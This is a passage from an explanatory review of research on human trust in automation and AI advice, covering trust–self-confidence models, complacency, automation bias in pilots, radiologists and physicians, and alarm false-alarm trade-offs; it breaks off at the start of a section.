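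The second experiment in Lee's dissertation used three automatic controllers. A time-series model based on operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in how much they used the controllers. In a third experiment, the model also described operators' behavior under different fault conditions, and the biases corresponded to their general attitudes toward automation.

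These figures are high for a model of human behavior, but the difference between trust and self-confidence accounts for only part of the variance the model explains. Gao and Lee note that the model also includes how much the operator used the controller before. People who rarely switch are easy to predict from their past behavior, whatever their reasons.

Operators also tended to use automatic control for all of a trial or none of it. A small change in the difference between trust and self-confidence can therefore produce a large change in use. Gao and Lee describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to simulated operators and found to resemble the earlier experimental results:

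probability of automatic control = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−5.13 × (*x* + 0.09)))

Here *x* is trust minus self-confidence, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms. The probability of automatic control is 88 percent when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3, 61 percent when the two are equal, and 25 percent when self-confidence exceeds trust by 0.3. It is above 50 percent when they are equal because the simulated operators had a slight bias toward the machine.

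This helps explain why improving a machine may not change how much people use it. An operator whose self-confidence is far above her trust in the machine will continue to work by hand after a modest improvement, but one whose trust and self-confidence are nearly equal may switch completely to the machine. A change in self-confidence can also cause an operator to switch, even if trust in the machine stays constant.

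### Why an unused machine stays unused

Operators can learn about some machines only by using them. If an operator doesn't trust such a machine enough to turn it on, she never sees it succeed, so she has no reason to trust it more.

In another example, a controller's true capability is 0.8, and two operators know they can each achieve 0.6 by hand. The first starts with trust of 0.65, so she uses the controller. She sees that it works well, her trust rises toward 0.8, and she continues to use it. The second starts with trust of 0.55, so he works by hand. Because he learns nothing about the controller, his trust stays at 0.55. A difference of 0.1 in initial trust therefore leads one operator to use the controller all the time and the other never to use it.

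Operators who trust a machine too much keep using it, which gives them a chance to discover their mistake. Those who trust it too little avoid using it, so they miss the evidence that would correct them. This makes disuse more likely to persist than misuse, but only when users can see the machine's failures. The officers of the Royal Majesty used their GPS constantly and still did not notice that it had lost its signal.

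Gao and Lee turned the loop into a computer model. Each simulated operator has a belief about the machine's capability, and the way this belief changes depends on whether she can currently see how the machine is performing. If she can, her belief moves toward the machine's actual capability:

new belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) / *k*

The number *k* describes the interface. If *k* is 1, the interface conveys the machine's capability perfectly. If *k* is 10, her belief closes only a tenth of the gap at each step. If she can't see how the machine is performing, her belief drifts back toward where it started:

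new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / *m*

A large *m* means that the drift is slow. Trust then follows belief with a further lag:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × new belief + random variation

When *s* is 0.3 and there is no random variation, this is the equation in the table above, with belief in place of performance. Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5, a value that had fitted the 1992 data well. Self-confidence changes the same way, based on the operator's belief about her own manual control. She switches to the machine when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than a threshold, and switches back to manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust by the same amount. Otherwise, she keeps doing what she was doing. Her choice then determines what she can observe next, and the cycle starts again.

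Gao and Lee used the model to compare two types of automation. Operators can see how well the first type is working even when they aren't relying on it, as an air traffic controller can with radar. They can judge the second type, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter, only by using it. In the simulation, both types developed a fault, and operators switched to manual control. After the fault ended, operators who could see the automation working returned to it sooner. Many of the others kept working by hand, although the automation was again better than they were. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some earlier experiments but not in others.

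Gao and Lee tested the model against data from an experiment by Katrina See in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in people's use of the automation across four conditions. However, Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data. Some settings also had little effect on the fit. In one condition, removing the lag between belief and trust reduced the fit only from 79 to 77 percent, so operators' use of the automation is weak evidence about whether that lag exists. Their trust ratings are better evidence, with a correlation of 0.90 between average ratings and the model's predictions in the same condition.

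The experiment also did not test whether people who avoid automation miss evidence that would lead them to trust it more. Every trial began under automatic control, so even operators who preferred to work by hand saw the automation operate. The results do support the idea that people who always leave a task to a machine may never find out that they could do it better. Operators could observe their own manual control only by taking over, and their self-confidence rose considerably when faults in the automation led them to do so.

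### Does trust begin with faith?

Muir and Moray found that faith, which goes beyond the evidence, was the best predictor of overall trust in a machine at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Muir had expected the reverse order, which is how trust between people develops.

In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment and did not find that order. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Jieun Lee's thesis describes the replication in detail. Twelve male students in Japan trained for at least eight sessions and then ran the nine versions of the plant. The analysis covered nine students, because the other three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant. At four points from the first use of automatic control to the main experiment, ratings of dependability explained 86 to 92 percent of the variance in overall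 trust, while ratings of faith explained 26 to 69 percent.

Long, Lee and colleagues then ran two more experiments (*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, 2022), the second with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at first in both experiments, and predictability and faith became important later. The claim that trust in machines starts with faith now looks doubtful.

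The success of dependability in predicting trust is harder to interpret. Operators rated how much they could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to rating how much they trusted it. The question about faith was whether the pump could cope with other situations in the future. Dependability might predict trust better simply because its question is worded more like the one about trust. The ratings were also strongly correlated with one another, and nine people are too few to separate the effects of the ratings with much confidence.

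Operators in the replication spent 63.9 percent of their time in automatic mode, compared with 11.67 percent in Muir and Moray's experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that her participants lacked confidence in their manual control. Differences between the two versions of the plant, and between Japanese and Western participants, could also have contributed.

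Three of the nine operators used only automatic control and three used only manual control, as the feedback loop would predict. But all of them had practiced both modes during training, so a lack of evidence about the machine probably does not fully explain this pattern. Trust was still related to use, but the correlation was only 0.31, whereas Muir and Moray had reported a high one.

### Beliefs about AI systems

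The plant's pump did only one job, but a person might ask the same AI system to correct an essay and then plan a trip, and it may be much better at one than the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. On each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the AI's answer or acted on their own.

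Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each new task. This seems too strict, because good performance on one task can be evidence of the system's overall quality. How much users should carry over depends on how closely the system's accuracy on different tasks is related, which they have little way of knowing.

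Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but at only about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. The benchmark treats a person's starting belief as if it came from earlier cases. For example, suppose a person believes the AI is right 70 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 7 of 10 cases right. If she then sees it get 4 of 10 new cases right, the combined record is 11 of 20, so her estimate should fall from 70 to 55 percent. At half the rate, it would fall only to 62.5 percent.

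Beliefs about AI therefore lag behind the evidence, as the operators' trust in the plant did. Carryover between tasks can make this worse. A user who moves from a task the AI does well to one it does badly starts by overestimating the AI and then corrects the estimate too slowly.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy were also the main influence on whether they accepted its answers. Self-confidence mattered less, and the evidence for its effect is weaker than in the plant. According to the paper's abstract, confident participants relied on the AI less than less confident participants with the same beliefs about it. But according to its introduction, self-confidence did not predict reliance once the analysis took beliefs into account.

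People may also learn little from seeing an AI correct someone else's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a simulated academic advisor. Some advisors missed an invalid course choice, while others made no mistakes. The advisor either worked without AI, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged problems by itself. Everyone received a valid schedule in the end.

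The advisor's mistakes lowered trust in the advisor, but seeing the AI correct them did not raise trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues had expected visible AI checks to shift some of the credit to the AI or to the advisor and AI as a team, but found no significant shift. Because the failures were the advisor's, the result does not show that people punish an AI's failures more than they reward its successes. Each participant also had only one session, and one successful correction is weak evidence of an AI's general reliability. Still, a company that tries to build trust in its AI by showing customers how it catches employees' errors may mainly lower their trust in the employees.

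### What outcome feedback changes

People usually need to find out whether an advisor's advice was right to learn how reliable it is, but participants in most experiments on AI advice never find out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

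Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback, again measuring how people working with AI performed relative to the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The table gives the estimates in standard deviations, with 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the analysis.

| Conditions | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
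|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback helps is tentative. It is stronger for conditions in which the AI explained its answers, where results were better with feedback by an estimated 0.60 standard deviations, although the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues found no clear difference in conditions without explanations. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether the AI is reliable. For instance, an explanation that mentions a blurred scan is more useful to a doctor who has often seen the AI fail on blurred scans.

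This account is plausible, but the data can't establish it. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for each of the other factors Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely but can't rule out unrecorded differences. Only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations.

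The average results may also understate what people can learn. Most studies reported performance across all trials, including early ones in which participants had seen few outcomes. Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data for three studies, in which participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when informative signals were available. This fits the distinction between systematic and random errors, since feedback can teach people when to overrule an AI only if its errors follow a pattern.

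The simplest implication for designers is to show users the outcome of each case as soon as it is known, next to the AI's answer, its explanation and the user's own judgment. Users need to see their own judgment so they can learn how accurate they are, as well as how accurate the AI is. An assistant that does several kinds of work should also show its record for each kind separately, since users otherwise tend to carry expectations from one task to another.

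A system could also weaken the feedback loop by running in the background while people work without it, then showing them what it would have recommended. People could then judge its performance even when they weren't using it. In Gao and Lee's simulation, making the system's performance visible at all times was enough to bring more operators back to it after a fault.

Feedback can come through sound as well as through a table of past results. In See's experiment with the juice plant, some operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Those who heard the informative sound had better-calibrated trust, and their trust adjusted faster when the automation failed.

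However, designers can't always show users how a decision turned out. A doctor may not find out for years that she and an AI both missed a tumor. A bank that follows an AI's advice to reject a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it sees the AI's mistakes only among the loans it approves. Incomplete feedback like this could make people more confident in the AI without making them any better at judging it.

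## Complacency and automation bias

The more Muir and Moray's operators trusted the pump in the pasteurization plant, the less they monitored it. This can be sensible, because an operator with several things to watch has to neglect some of them. But she may then be looking elsewhere when the pump fails. Researchers use the terms "complacency" and "automation bias" for relying too much on a machine in this way, and they disagree about when such reliance is a mistake.

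### Failing to monitor and failing to decide

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A person can be complacent for hours while the machine works well and there is nothing to decide, whereas automation bias affects decisions, such as whether to turn a ship or send a patient for a biopsy.

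The officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have failed in both monitoring and decision-making. They went more than 34 hours without comparing the GPS position with the Loran-C position, and they kept to their course after the lookouts' warnings.

Overreliance on automation can lead to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors when they follow a machine's wrong recommendation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, describes two ways in which people make commission errors. They may act on the recommendation without checking it against other information, or they may follow it despite having information that contradicts it. Telling people to look at their instruments more often could help with the first problem but not the second.

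### Machines that never change

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Participants in a flight simulation had to keep a target centered with a joystick, manage fuel and watch a set of engine gauges. Automation corrected most of the gauge malfunctions, and participants had to correct the rest. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at about 87 or 56 percent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

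After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected about four fifths. Average reliability was the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. People seem to see little reason to keep checking a machine that always performs the same way.

Parasuraman and colleagues then repeated the test with the gauges as the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Neither hard-to-read gauges nor automation alone can therefore explain why people missed failures when they also had other tasks.

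Most real automation fails far less often than the automation in this experiment did. An autopilot that handled only 87 percent of problems would not stay in service for long. People probably monitor a more reliable machine even less, but these results can't show how much less.

### Flying with an imperfect aid

Skitka's first experiment measured both omission and commission errors. She appears to have published it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

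Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that their gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
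| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting the other results from the total.)

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but her averages give 59 percent, so accounts of this experiment can differ. She may have confused their accuracy with the rate at which they followed wrong instructions.

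Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed, for a net gain of 5. That is a loss of about half a correct response per failure and a gain of about an eighth per success. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about 20 percent of events. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, because people would notice that the aid had become worse.

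The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students estimated on average that it announced 81 percent. By the standards of calibration they trusted it too little, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Their sense of responsibility for the task mattered more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka asked students how often they thought the aid had failed, and those who gave higher estimates made fewer errors. This supports the idea that students who expect more failures check more. In her summary, however, Skitka reverses the result, writing that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

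In Skitka's next experiment, 96 students working in pairs did no better than 48 working alone, even though both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment did not test whether a colleague whose only job was to watch would help. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

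### An explanation based on attention

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, a shift of attention away from what the machine is handling. Their model works roughly as follows:

1. A person's attitudes toward technology, together with how reliable and consistent the machine has been, make her more or less inclined to leave things to it.
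2. Other tasks compete for her attention.
3. She gives less attention to the automated task. She may look at it less often, or look at it without taking in what she sees.
4. As a result, she knows less about the current state of the process or the facts of the case.
5. As long as the machine works, nothing bad happens. This makes her more inclined to leave things to it, and she pays even less attention.
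6. When the machine fails, her inattention becomes an error. If the machine reports nothing, she makes an omission error, and if it gives a wrong recommendation, she makes a commission error.
7. If she notices the failure, she trusts the machine less and starts paying attention again.

The model fits the 1993 results well. When participants had only the gauges to watch, nothing competed for their attention. When reliability varied, the unreliable periods interrupted the cycle in step 5. Step 3 also explains how someone can look straight at a gauge and still follow an instruction that contradicts it.

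The evidence on personal attitudes is less favorable to the model. In one condition of Singh and colleagues' questionnaire experiment, people who scored high on complacency detected more of the automation's failures than low scorers did. The model can accommodate this result because it separates an inclination to be complacent from actual inattention and includes other influences on both. But it could also accommodate the opposite result, so either finding gives it little support. To test the model properly, researchers need to measure attention directly instead of inferring it from errors.

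### How often should people check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. They argued that researchers had called people complacent without showing that they had done anything wrong. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person with several things to watch can't attend to all of them at once.
2. How often she should check each one depends on how often it goes wrong and how much harm an unnoticed fault would do.
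3. She should therefore check a very reliable machine only rarely.
4. Even if she checks it exactly as often as she should, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails.
5. A missed failure therefore doesn't show that she was complacent. Researchers also need to know how often she checked and how often she should have.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows the force of the argument. Suppose that each check costs an operator *c* in lost attention, that faults begin *r* times per hour on average, and that an unnoticed fault costs *k* per hour. If she checks every *T* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for about *T*/2 hours. Her total cost per hour is

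*c*/*T* + *r* × *k* × *T*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* × *k*))

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit of value each time she checks a machine and 50 units for each hour a fault goes unnoticed. If a fault begins once in 100 hours on average, she should check every 2 hours. If faults become a hundred times rarer, she should check every 20 hours, and a fault will then go unnoticed for 10 hours on average instead of 1. Someone who looked only at this delay would conclude that she had become careless, even though she was checking as often as she should.

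This does not excuse the Royal Majesty's officers. Reading the Loran-C took only moments and a grounding can kill people, so 34 hours was too long to go without checking it, however reliable the GPS had been.

Most experiments don't meet Moray and Inagaki's standard. The 1993 experiment showed that people in the constant-reliability group detected fewer failures, but not how often they should have looked at the gauges. People in the variable-reliability group may have been checking too often. One way to find out would be to compare the groups' scores on the remaining tasks. If the variable-reliability group detected more failures and did just as well on those tasks, the constant-reliability group could have checked the gauges more often without doing worse on them.

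Skitka found no significant difference in joystick tracking between students with the automated aid and students without it, and the two groups reported equal effort. If the students with the aid had wisely shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have tracked the target better. The attention they saved doesn't seem to have helped them, although the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

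Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey came closer to the standard in 2008. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to verify it and recorded which ones participants looked at. This measures checking directly, so researchers can identify a person who checks too little even when the aid is right. However, it compares people with someone who verifies everything, and Moray and Inagaki argued that complete verification isn't always worth the effort.

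*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection most directly. It defines the best pattern of visual checks in a flight simulation with several tasks and assigns a penalty to the pattern a person follows. When applied to earlier data, the model gave higher penalties to people whose automation was constant and highly reliable. This suggests that their monitoring was inefficient, but not necessarily that they checked too little, because the model also penalizes checking too often. The model also implies that the best pattern does not depend on how reliable the automation is. This conflicts with Moray and Inagaki's third step, at least for this simulation, though the result depends on the penalties the model assigns.

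There is good evidence that people miss failures when a reliable machine does part of their work, but much less evidence that they check the machine too little given their other tasks.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

The same objection applies to decisions. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so following an instruction that contradicted a gauge was clearly a mistake. A radiologist judging a faint shadow on an X-ray has no such certainty. If she knows that an AI system is usually better than she is at this, she has good reason to give its assessment some weight, which will sometimes lead her to follow it when it is wrong.

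If a person uses an AI that is more accurate than she is, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. An experimenter who tested her only on the AI's errors would then find that she got every case wrong. To show that she was biased, the experimenter would need evidence that she gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified, or that she ignored signs that it was wrong.

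The attentional model is also harder to apply here. A radiologist who studies one image with an AI's opinion beside it may have nothing else competing for her attention. If she still follows wrong advice, the advice may be changing how she interprets what she sees rather than stopping her from looking.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would follow wrong suggestions from an AI. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

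| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the automated suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists rated more mammograms correctly, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half correctly. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not have found that the less experienced radiologists were more vulnerable to wrong ones.

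Newer evidence on experience is more encouraging. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, a resident saw either a reasonable estimate or a deliberately wrong one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

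Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the senior residents' median confidence in an estimate was 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for junior residents. In Lee and See's terms, the senior residents' trust had much better resolution.

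Unlike Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists, the senior residents resisted wrong estimates, probably in part because they read descriptions of the findings instead of looking at images. An estimate of 80 percent risk contradicts a written description of a harmless-looking lump, but not an ambiguous image. Wrong estimates were also about as common as reasonable ones, which made it easier to notice that the AI was unreliable. The study had only ten residents at each level, so the result is less certain than the percentages make it appear.

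Neither experiment included cases without AI, so the junior residents' drop of 32 percentage points combines the benefit of reasonable estimates with the harm of wrong ones. If the residents would have been right in 60 percent of cases by themselves, reasonable estimates raised their accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 15. If they would have been right in 75 percent, wrong estimates caused nearly all of the drop.

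### Physicians and language models

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomized trial of wrong advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The 44 physicians in the trial, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, all the recommendations were sound. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

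In a trial of physicians trained in AI, those who received only sound LLM recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. Their training evidently did not prevent the flawed advice from affecting them. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites the trial as evidence that LLMs can systematically influence clinical judgment. That conclusion is fair for flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether physicians who use an LLM do better or worse than those who don't, because every participant had access to a model's recommendations.

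A later simulation did make that comparison. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the physicians had no AI and couldn't look anything up.

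The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors. The assistant was wrong in more than a third of consultations, partly because the researchers had chosen cases for their difficulty. It also ran in the background when physicians couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without its influence.

| AI's suggestion | Physicians who agreed when they couldn't see it | Physicians who agreed when they could see it |
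|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 57 percent of cases if they saw its suggestion and 40 percent if the suggestion was hidden. The AI's influence therefore accounts for at most about 16 of the 57 percentage points. Even that effect is uncertain, because after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the increase was 17 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

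Seeing the AI's suggestion increased physicians' agreement with it by about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The physicians showed little sign of being able to tell which suggestions to use. These are raw counts from a small study, but they resemble Schemmer and colleagues' results with hotel reviews, where people accepted harmful advice almost as often as helpful advice.

The assistant still helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the correct one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the AI and 62.3 percent without it. Their first choice was correct in 57.0 percent of consultations with the AI and 47.8 percent without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. A physician can add the AI's diagnosis to her list without giving up her own, so longer lists may offer some protection against wrong advice.

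The benefit seemed to come almost entirely from difficult cases. In the hardest quarter, accuracy rose by about 44 percentage points with the AI, and in the easiest quarter it fell by about 8. The analysis exaggerates this pattern, which would otherwise suggest that AI advice does harm when physicians don't need it. Cusacovich and colleagues judged a case's difficulty by how well physicians did on it without AI, which they measured in only about three consultations per case. A case in which those physicians were unlucky would count as hard, and results with the AI would then look better by comparison. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis.

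There are other reasons to be cautious about the overall gain. Physicians in ordinary practice can consult reference works or colleagues, so they might gain less from the assistant. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. The consultations took place in spring 2025, and the assistant was built on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. A newer model would probably be wrong less often, but physicians might also be less likely to notice its errors.

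### Harm from wrong advice and the net effect

An AI system can mislead people whenever it is wrong and still improve their decisions on average. The net effect depends on how often it is wrong as well as how people respond:

net effect = share of advice that is right × gain when it is right − share that is wrong × loss when it is wrong

Experiments with planted errors are designed to measure how people perform when the advice is wrong, and researchers choose the share of wrong advice to make that easier. The advice was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and in about half of the cases in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. Average accuracy in such an experiment therefore can't show what would happen in a hospital whose AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases.

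*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several large clinical trials that measure the net effect of AI assistance. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with almost 106,000 participants, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Their reading workload was 44 percent lower. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with AI and 40.4 percent without it.

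These results show that the benefits of correct advice outweighed whatever harm the wrong advice did, but the clinicians may still have been subject to automation bias. The Swedish trial also changed how the clinic organized its reading, so its results can't be attributed to the AI's advice alone.

A net effect near zero is harder to interpret. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians failed to benefit from a model that was usually right, so the main problem looks more like disuse than automation bias. Measures to make them more skeptical of AI could have made this worse.

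Averages also treat all errors as equally serious. In the study of radiology residents, the wrong estimates for malignant cases understated the risk. Junior residents recommended the right next step for 92 percent of malignant cases when the estimate was reasonable, but only 48 percent when it was wrong. A system could improve average accuracy by preventing many unnecessary scans and still do more harm than good if it also led physicians to miss a few cancers.

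## False alarms, missed events and trust in warnings

A program that checks scans for cancer can miss a case or flag a healthy patient. Its designers can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common, and the two errors affect users differently. The same is true of smoke detectors, cockpit warnings and other alarms.

### Hits, misses and the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on uncertain evidence. An alarm from a warning system counts as a hit if there is a danger and a false alarm if there isn't. Silence counts as a miss if there is a danger and a correct rejection if there isn't.

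Many warning systems in effect give each case a score and sound an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer dangers but produces more false alarms. Only better sensors or a better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once. In safety-critical work, designers tend to set the threshold low because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common the danger is. Suppose that 1 percent of cases are dangerous, and that a system detects 95 percent of these and sounds a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

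| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16 percent) are true, because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones. When no alarm sounds, danger is present in 5 of 9,410 cases (about 0.05 percent).

People find such problems much easier when they see counts like these instead of probabilities. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely it was that a patient with a positive test result was ill. The physicians answered correctly in 10 percent of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46 percent when they saw counts.

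Designers could raise the threshold so that a larger share of alarms are true. Under the bell-shaped distributions that the theory usually assumes, cutting false alarms from 495 to 99 would make about 46 percent of alarms true, but the system would miss about 17 dangers instead of 5.

### Why false alarms can be worth answering

Someone who knows that five out of six alarms are false may be tempted to ignore most of them. Whether this is a mistake depends on what a response costs and how much harm it prevents. Responding is worthwhile if

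share of alarms that are true × harm prevented > cost of responding

When 16 percent of alarms are correct, responding is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than about six times the loss from responding. Suppose that each response causes a loss of 1 unit and always prevents the harm, and that each danger that gets no response causes a loss of 100. Over the 10,000 cases, a person who answers every alarm loses 590 units from responding and 500 from the five dangers that the system missed. Her total loss is 1,090, compared with 10,000 if she ignored every alarm.

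In experiments, people often respond to alarms at about the rate that the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor policy here, as it is with AI advice. A person who responded to about 95 of the 590 alarms without being able to tell which were true would catch only about 15 of the 95 dangers that set off alarms, and her total cost would be about 8,600.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

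Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, distinguished two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system signals a problem, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. Since "reliance" usually means any use of a machine's output, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower sense. Excessive reliance on silence is a form of complacency.

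In principle, false alarms should lower compliance and misses should lower reliance on silence. If the system in the example produced twice as many false alarms, the share of alarms that were true would fall from 16 to 9 percent, but silence would still be wrong only about 0.06 percent of the time. If it missed 10 dangers instead of 5, silence would be wrong twice as often, but the share of true alarms would fall only to 15 percent. A user who noticed many false alarms would therefore have good reason to doubt the next alarm, but almost no new reason to doubt silence.

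In Meyer's experiment, students classified items in a simulated production process with help from a warning light. They partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but throughout the experiment they kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

### Testing whether the two are independent

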